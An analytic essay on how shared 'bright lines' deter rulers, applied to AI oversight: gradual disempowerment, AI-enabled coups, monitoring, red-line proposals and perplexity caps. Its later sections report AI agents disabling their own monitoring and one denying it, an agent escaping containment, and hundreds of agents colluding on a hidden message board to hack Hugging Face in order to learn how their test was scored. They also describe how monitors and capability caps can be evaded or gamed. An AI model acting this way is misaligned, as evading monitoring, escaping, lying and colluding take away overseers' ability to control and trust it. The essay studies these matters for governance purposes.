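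The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey shows how a bright line can help a leader who is expanding his own power. On the night of 15 July, a group of officers tried to seize power and sought help from the secular opposition. Opposition parties and secular officers had strong reasons to want Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gone, but they sided with him against the plotters, and the coup failed within hours. This is about as good an example as we have of rival groups uniting at once against an obvious breach. Erdoğan called the coup "a gift from God." His approval rating rose to 68%, his government dismissed around 100,000 public employees, and nine months later voters narrowly approved a presidential system built around him. Turks agreed that soldiers should not take power, but they had never agreed on a limit to what Erdoğan had been doing for years.

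Term limits should be among the easiest lines to defend, because anyone can count a ruler's terms. In February 2016 Bolivians voted in a referendum to keep theirs, which would have barred President Evo Morales from running again. His party went to the constitutional court, which ruled in late 2017 that the limit violated his human rights. Large crowds marched to demand that he "respect the referendum," but he ran again.

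Morales fell only after the election of October 2019, when the opposition accused him of fraud and observers from the Organization of American States said they had found evidence of it. Other researchers later disputed some of that evidence. So the more doubtful of the two breaches was the one that brought him down. Timing may explain this better than clarity. The court's ruling came two years before anyone could vote on it, whereas a disputed count requires people to act within weeks. The army also turned against him the second time, which helps explain the difference.

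Cleary and Öztürk doubted that Bolivian democracy would recover soon, but Morales's party won the October 2020 election and his opponents gave up power. This makes the irregular removal of a leader look somewhat less destructive than they feared, though Thailand fits their argument well.

Five cases are too few to establish causation. Oppositions may turn to desperate methods because they see that the leader is about to win for good, in which case the methods are partly a result of their losing position. Correa's opponents also benefited from an economic downturn that began in 2014. The officers who attempted the Turkish coup had ties to a religious movement that had been Erdoğan's ally for a decade, so treating their decision as a strategy of "the opposition" is a stretch.

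Williamson and colleagues compare five democracies that survived with similar ones that didn't. They match South Korea, where President Lee Myung-bak began restricting the media and repressing opponents in 2008, with Hungary under Orbán. The two countries started with similar electoral democracy scores, 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1. Like Laebens and Lührmann (2021), they study democracies that survived serious erosion to learn what stops it once it has begun.

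Their answer is mostly that leaders blundered. In every case of survival, economic mismanagement or high-level corruption led to protests, and the leader then overestimated his support or underestimated the institutions that could check him, and lost office through an election or impeachment. Leaders who succeeded were better at avoiding such mistakes, or at blaming them on an enemy. Thaksin's downfall also began with a financial scandal. His opponents had tried to rally people against his alleged corruption after the 2005 election, with little success. Then in early 2006 his family sold a stake in a telecoms company for about $2 billion without paying tax, which set off a wave of protests.

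This evidence suggests that a visible breach mattered in many of the failures, but more often a breach of financial honesty than of the constitution. That agrees with Carey and colleagues' finding that Trump's supporters and opponents came closest to agreeing about the conduct of officials. It is also a problem for the coordination school, because if people rally against a leader for stealing, and the courts recover as a side effect, nobody needed a bright line around the courts. However, Williamson and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and an outsider can nearly always find a blunder in the record of a leader who fell.

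Two recent presidents crossed constitutional lines openly. In December 2022, Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Within hours, Congress had removed him and police had arrested him. In December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. Within about three hours, legislators, including some from his own party, had pushed past soldiers and voted it down.

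These are the quickest and clearest successes in the evidence, but both presidents were already unpopular and faced hostile legislatures. When Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress just as openly in 1992, most Peruvians approved. The army supported him, and the public despised the legislature.

### The breaches that never happen

A leader as popular as Fujimori was in 1992 can risk a blatant breach, and a leader as cornered as Castillo may feel that he has nothing to lose. Rulers between these extremes usually won't cross a line they expect people to defend. The breaches that researchers can observe are therefore a biased sample.

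Suppose 100 rulers would all like to cancel an election, and people would resist in 60 of the countries. Each ruler has a 90% chance of predicting correctly whether his people would resist, and he cancels only if he expects no resistance. Then 36 of the 40 rulers who would face no resistance cancel, as do 6 of the 60 who would face it. A researcher who studies the 42 cancelled elections finds resistance to only 6, or 14%. She might conclude that cancelling an election is fairly safe, even though people would have resisted in most of the countries, and 54 of those rulers held back because they expected it.

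If the rulers judge correctly only 70% of the time, 46 of them cancel, and 18 of those 46 (39%) meet resistance. The line now looks almost three times as effective, even though the public is no readier to resist than before. Records of actual breaches therefore partly reflect how well informed rulers are.

The same bias appears in Cason and Mui's experiments, where the researchers could see the whole process. In games that lasted an unknown number of rounds and allowed messages, both citizens resisted 33% of the time in the first three rounds with the same partners, but only 16.3% of the time in later rounds. Pairs who resisted successfully had often deterred their leader from further abuse, so the remaining abuses fell mainly on pairs who had already failed. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that citizens became discouraged. Leaders also gave up abusing both citizens after the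 first few rounds, so an observer who started in round 11 would have seen very little of the kind of abuse that citizens resisted best.

This bias makes failures such as Venezuela's weaker evidence against bright lines than they seem, though not evidence in favour of them. Maduro may have gone ahead because he knew the army would stay loyal. A theory that uses bright lines to explain both resistance and the absence of breaches needs an independent way to tell when rulers fear resistance.

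One way to test whether bright lines deter rulers is to look for rulers who change their methods after seeing a line defended elsewhere. Tucker (2009), in *Electoral Fraud*, suggests that rulers in the region learned from the colour revolutions to manipulate elections before polling day, because last-minute falsification had proved an unreliable way to keep power. They could, for example, keep rivals off the ballot or off television. If he is right, the revolutions made rulers warier of the kind of cheating that had brought out crowds, and rulers moved to kinds that gave people no obvious day on which to gather.

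Not all of them did, as Belarus and Venezuela show. Some rulers even steal far more votes than they need. The political scientist Alberto Simpser has argued that an absurdly large victory can help a ruler by persuading everyone that opposing him is hopeless, in which case he wants people to notice the fraud.

An honest count is therefore hard to interpret. The ruler may have feared what people would do if he tampered with the votes, or he may have already secured the result months before.

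## Would people overseeing AI systems have a shared line?

South Korean legislators knew at once that Yoon had declared martial law, because he announced it on television. An AI system that screens tax returns or writes software will seldom do anything so easy to recognise. Its authority comes from the task it was given, so its overseers must decide whether it has gone beyond that task, often from records that few other people see.

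Researchers who study the control of AI rarely use Weingast's model, so applying it to overseers requires a lot of inference. A ruler keeps a self-enforcing limit because he expects resistance if he breaks it, but nobody knows how reliably an AI system would respond to the prospect of resistance. A bright line for AI might therefore work mainly by showing overseers when to stop a system, and less by deterring the system itself. It could still deter the people who give the system orders.

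### Handing over authority in useful steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system trying to take it. On this account, governments and markets mostly serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers who will obey. If AI does this work more cheaply, the institutions keep running but have less reason to do what people want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

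Most steps towards this outcome would be useful. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers may save money, and a competitor that insists on human decisions may go out of business. States face similar pressure from rival states. Any limit would require people to give up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more reason they have to get around the limit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop the process, partly because firms that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion.

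In this account, people can gradually lose power without anyone committing a transgression, which is its most awkward feature for the coordination school. Every AI system could do exactly what its owner specified, so a citizen who wanted to protest would have no broken rule to point to. Kulveit and colleagues suggest possible measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they don't say which levels would be dangerous. A round number like 50% might serve as a focal point, but people would need to trust the measurement and have some reason to think that 50% was much worse than 45%.

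The political theory also suggests that the people best placed to object would often be the ones who benefit, like the group that Weingast's ruler pays to stay quiet. A manager whose department meets its targets thanks to an AI system has little reason to complain about how much the system decides. The theory suggests too that people would get used to each step before the next one came, as they do with rulers.

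Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He thinks skilled professionals who lose their jobs may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. These examples make a passive slide into disempowerment less plausible, but they don't show that people would resist at the same point. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists," whose livelihoods depend on AI, facing a bloc of people who have lost out. Little and colleagues' model suggests that a clear rule would have only a small effect in a society that polarised.

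### When nobody is left to refuse

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could seize power by replacing those people with AI. In its explanation, which is close to the coordination school's, mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader whose robots and drones obeyed only him would not need to worry about what soldiers expect of each other.

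Applying Dragu and Polborn's reasoning about officials to Forethought's scenario shows how this could happen without any one step standing out. Suppose a president orders a tax agency with 100 officials to harass his opponents. Each official has a 60% chance of refusing, and the order fails if at least 40 refuse. The agency replaces ten officials at a time with AI that always obeys.

| Officials left | Refusals to expect | Share of those left who must refuse |
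|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 80 | 48 | 50% |
| 70 | 42 | 57% |
| 60 | 36 | 67% |
| 40 | 24 | 100% |
| 30 | 18 | No share is enough |

The fourth round of replacements matters most, because it takes the expected refusals from 42 to 36. Yet it looks like the third and the fifth, and each round might make processing tax returns faster and cheaper. The check could fail even earlier, because officials who can see their numbers falling will be more afraid of refusing alone.

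Many of these changes could be lawful. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that AI could greatly expand an American president's power within existing legal doctrine. For instance, officials have never had the resources to enforce every law, so they choose which violations to pursue. A president who used AI to detect and pursue every violation could say he was only being thorough. A court that struck this down would have to explain why a president may not enforce the laws Congress passed.

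AI could also make it harder for people to learn what others know. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which the government sends citizens AI-generated messages tailored to their individual worries. A parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, reads that it undermines due process. Both know that there is a scandal, but each may have a different idea of what it is about, so it no longer works as what the coordination school would call a public signal.

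Forethought describes a more direct version of this problem in a scenario where most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for advice. Coup plotters hack into the system and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This message resembles the public news in Tyson and Smith's model, except that the plotters made it up. All the officers might oppose the coup and still give in, because each believes the rest have accepted it.

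These scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when Forethought published them, and militaries willing to rely on it. They also assume that a leader can get obedient AI adopted despite objections. The best time to resist might be while it is being adopted, since soldiers and officials could still refuse to hand over their jobs. But they would be resisting a procurement decision, which few people would recognise as an attack on democracy.

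### Error or overreach?

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had weakened its internal safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents did this while carrying out tasks, and one later denied it. They had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said that this could be a harmless excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) also describes the cause as unknown. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the tasks were ordinary coding work and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

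Overseers who read about this could reasonably disagree about whether the agents made a mistake or were evading control, even if they all had the same records. Suppose a system that tends to evade control would weaken its monitoring in 20% of tasks like these, and a harmless but overeager one would do so in 2%. An engineer who initially sees a 5% chance that the system is evasive should raise her estimate to about 34% after one incident. A regulator who starts at 50% should raise his to about 91%. If each would shut the system down only when their estimate was above 50%, the regulator would shut it down and the engineer would not.

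The engineer and the regulator agree that monitoring is essential and that the agents weakened it. They lack a compound consensus because they disagree about whether the agents violated a principle or misread an instruction. People have the same difficulty judging a leader who might be a reformer or a closet autocrat, but they can at least look at his career and his friends. An AI system's denial is also hard to interpret, because even a false denial could be another mistake rather than a lie.

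Overseers could avoid much of this disagreement by basing the line on what a system does rather than on its motives. They might agree in advance to stop any agent that changes how it is monitored without written approval from a named person. The engineer and the regulator could then check the records and reach the same answer. A term limit works similarly, since nobody has to know why a president wants a third term.

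This rule would have settled whether a routine instruction counts as permission, which was the question in October's incidents. But clear lines can usually be evaded, and a system could follow this one and still escape scrutiny, for example by working where the monitor doesn't look. A rule that overseers wrote in response to one incident might not cover the next.

### What one overseer can do alone

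The best argument that overseers can manage without a shared line is that one of them may be able to act alone. A citizen can't remove a president by herself, but an engineer with the right access can often shut down an AI system without having to guess what anyone else will do.

Suppose five overseers each have a 30% chance of deciding to stop a dangerous system, and they decide independently. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that somebody does is about 83%. If three must agree, the chance is about 16%. A company that wants reliable oversight therefore has a reason to give each of several people the power to stop a system alone.

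That power has two weaknesses. If all five overseers rely on the same misleading report, their decisions aren't independent, and the chance that any of them acts could be as low as 30%. They may also stop harmless systems. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given month, the company will have at least one needless shutdown in about 23% of months. Its managers may then take the power away from most of the overseers because shutdowns are expensive, which would sound like a sensible reason.

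A company will sometimes stop on its own. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it. The escape was a fairly clear breach, since the agent was either inside the environment or outside it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

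Overseers of AI systems also have the advantage of records, since a company can log every command its agents run, whereas a ruler can give a secret order by word of mouth. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. In this system, another OpenAI model reviews the agents' sessions afterwards, including their internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

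This is harder than it sounds because there are so many sessions. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions in a month and overstep in ten of them. The reviewing model catches nine of the ten, but also flags 0.5% of the harmless sessions, which is about 500. Only about one in 57 of the cases sent to a human reviewer is then a real problem, and the reviewer may become careless after the first hundred. Forethought adds that some misuse looks like ordinary legal activity in any single session and can be seen only across many. It recommends that companies review patterns of use over time as well as individual requests.

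A log is also not a public signal, since it may give three engineers excellent evidence and leave regulators, customers and rival companies with none. That doesn't matter if one of the engineers can stop the system, but it is a serious problem if the head of the company is misusing it, because the engineers would then need outside help.

Well-designed AI might even be better than people at refusing together. An official who considers refusing an illegal order has to worry about what her colleagues will do. Copies of a model trained to refuse such orders don't have that problem, because they would all tend to refuse for the same reason. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and not to assist with coups. But the copies would also tend to fail together if the training missed a case or someone had tampered with it. This is one reason Forethought wants armies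 to use AI from several independent developers.

It also acknowledges that people may not trust AI to decide when an order is illegal. In one scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots would then be unreliable when the two conflict, which is when refusal matters most.

### Writing the line in advance

Weingast thinks citizens usually need a constitution or a pact to establish shared limits, and AI's overseers still have time to write one. Forethought similarly argues for acting early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power with AI, because even powerful leaders now have a reason to support limits that would protect them from each other. Forethought suggests that if they reached a broad consensus now, they could keep each other in check later. Whigs and Tories had a comparable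 reason to agree on a list of limits in 1689, since neither could be sure the next king would be on its side.

Several groups have proposed such lines. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, but left the choice of lines to them. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a global framework within another year, Al Jazeera reported. They had not reached an agreement by early December.

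The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Two of them are that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and that none should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence. The others concern weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deceiving the people who design or regulate AI.

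In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft requires the models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Some of the lines in these proposals are much clearer than others. Overseers can test whether a model accepts shutdown by trying to shut it down, though a model might behave differently in a test. They can often find out whether a system has copied itself. Self-improvement is harder to judge, because a person who approves thousands of AI-written changes without reading them has arguably given explicit approval. The word "unduly" is almost no help, since overseers could argue about whether any increase in a system's influence is undue, just as citizens argue about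 the abuse of emergency powers.

The proposals also differ in who would need to coordinate. Microsoft can enforce its code without anyone else's agreement, so the code doesn't need to be a focal point, but Microsoft can also change it alone. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement, which would be much harder to reach or abandon.

Many companies have written a third kind of line, based on what a model can do rather than what it has done. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training build biological weapons. If a model reaches such a threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold back.

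Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, points out that people can agree to these "if-then" commitments even if they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects no dangerous capabilities for decades gives up nothing by promising to respond if they appear. Sixteen companies signed commitments of this general kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But agreeing on whether the "if" has been met requires accurate tests, and Open Philanthropy doubts that testing is on track to play the role people expect.

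### A limit on perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that such limits would help people stay in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

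They suggested perplexity as a shared measure, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word fragment is as uncertain as a guess about a coin toss. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means a better prediction. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text.

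According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

Perplexity is attractive as a focal point because it is a single number and is harder to dispute than whether a system has gained undue influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a commentator who considers it much better than computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

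Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compares the loss of some well-known models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. The four models below are all from OpenAI, which avoids the problem of comparing models from different companies.

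| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed never to let loss fall below 0.89, the rule would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure, because the result depends on the mix of training data and the format of the test. Unlike on most tests, companies would want a bad score. A company could, for instance, exclude the kind of code used in the test from its training data. The model would then predict that code poorly but might still be very good at other things.

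His third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Tucker suspects that some rulers likewise switched to other methods of cheating after the colour revolutions.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap might still achieve. He found that among models anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as those of the best models. If capability scores were rising by 10 points a year, a cap might therefore slow this only to about 5. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into other methods.

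Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would probably track danger better than perplexity does, but rival companies may find it harder to coordinate around, a drawback he doesn't discuss. Companies can disagree about where to set the limit even on a single measure. If there are several, they can also disagree about how to weigh them and what to do if a model passes one limit but not the others.

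Neither proposal yet sets a bright line. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They said the limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, which is a matter of judgement. A perplexity of exactly 2 would at least stand out, but each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so a score of 2 at OpenAI wouldn't mean the same as one at Anthropic. A company could therefore cross the limit without its rivals knowing. Its rivals might also wrongly suspect it of crossing and abandon the agreement.

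A neutral body could solve part of this by testing every model on the same secret text. It would serve as the trusted institution in Hadfield and Weingast's theory. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The companies would still have to agree on a limit, and each would prefer one that its rivals would reach first.

### Why a company may not stop alone

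OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind. Anthropic had already acted on a similar belief in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It said that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

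This is a stag hunt if Anthropic would most like everyone to pause and least like to pause alone. With Skyrms's payoffs, it should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that its rivals will too. Suppose it has four important rivals, and each is independently 90% likely to keep to a joint pause. The chance that all four do is about 66%, so Anthropic would not pause, and neither would any rival that reasoned the same way.

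Critics doubt that the problem is only one of coordination. A November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision. If a company would rather race ahead while its rivals pause, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and a bright line would not be enough to stop it. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has this preference or would pause if its rivals did, because it would drop a unilateral commitment in either case.

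The decision also shows a limit on what a single overseer can do. One engineer may be able to stop one system, and one company may be able to stop all of its own systems, but neither can stop other companies' systems. The coordination problem that seemed to disappear inside the company therefore comes back between companies and between countries.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

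Few incidents could be more likely to produce agreement than the break-in. It had an outside victim, it became public, and the company responsible did not defend it. OpenAI called it a "warning shot."

People agreed much less about which line the agents had crossed. The break-in comes close to the IDAIS red line on cyberattacks, but that line covers attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, and people could argue about whether this one did. They could also disagree about who was at fault. Someone who blames the agents may want limits on how capable or independent AI can become, while someone who blames OpenAI for failing to isolate the agents may want better security and damages. California blamed OpenAI when it sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

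The companies and governments also had not agreed beforehand on how they would respond to such an attack. In the coordination school's terms, they had a public signal but no shared plan for acting on it. They responded separately over several months. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September to adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI, and OpenAI proposed its limits on capability in November. The break-in may have prompted each of these steps, but the companies were also responding to rapid advances in AI and to other incidents.

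The closest thing to a joint response was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate." According to The Next Web, they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
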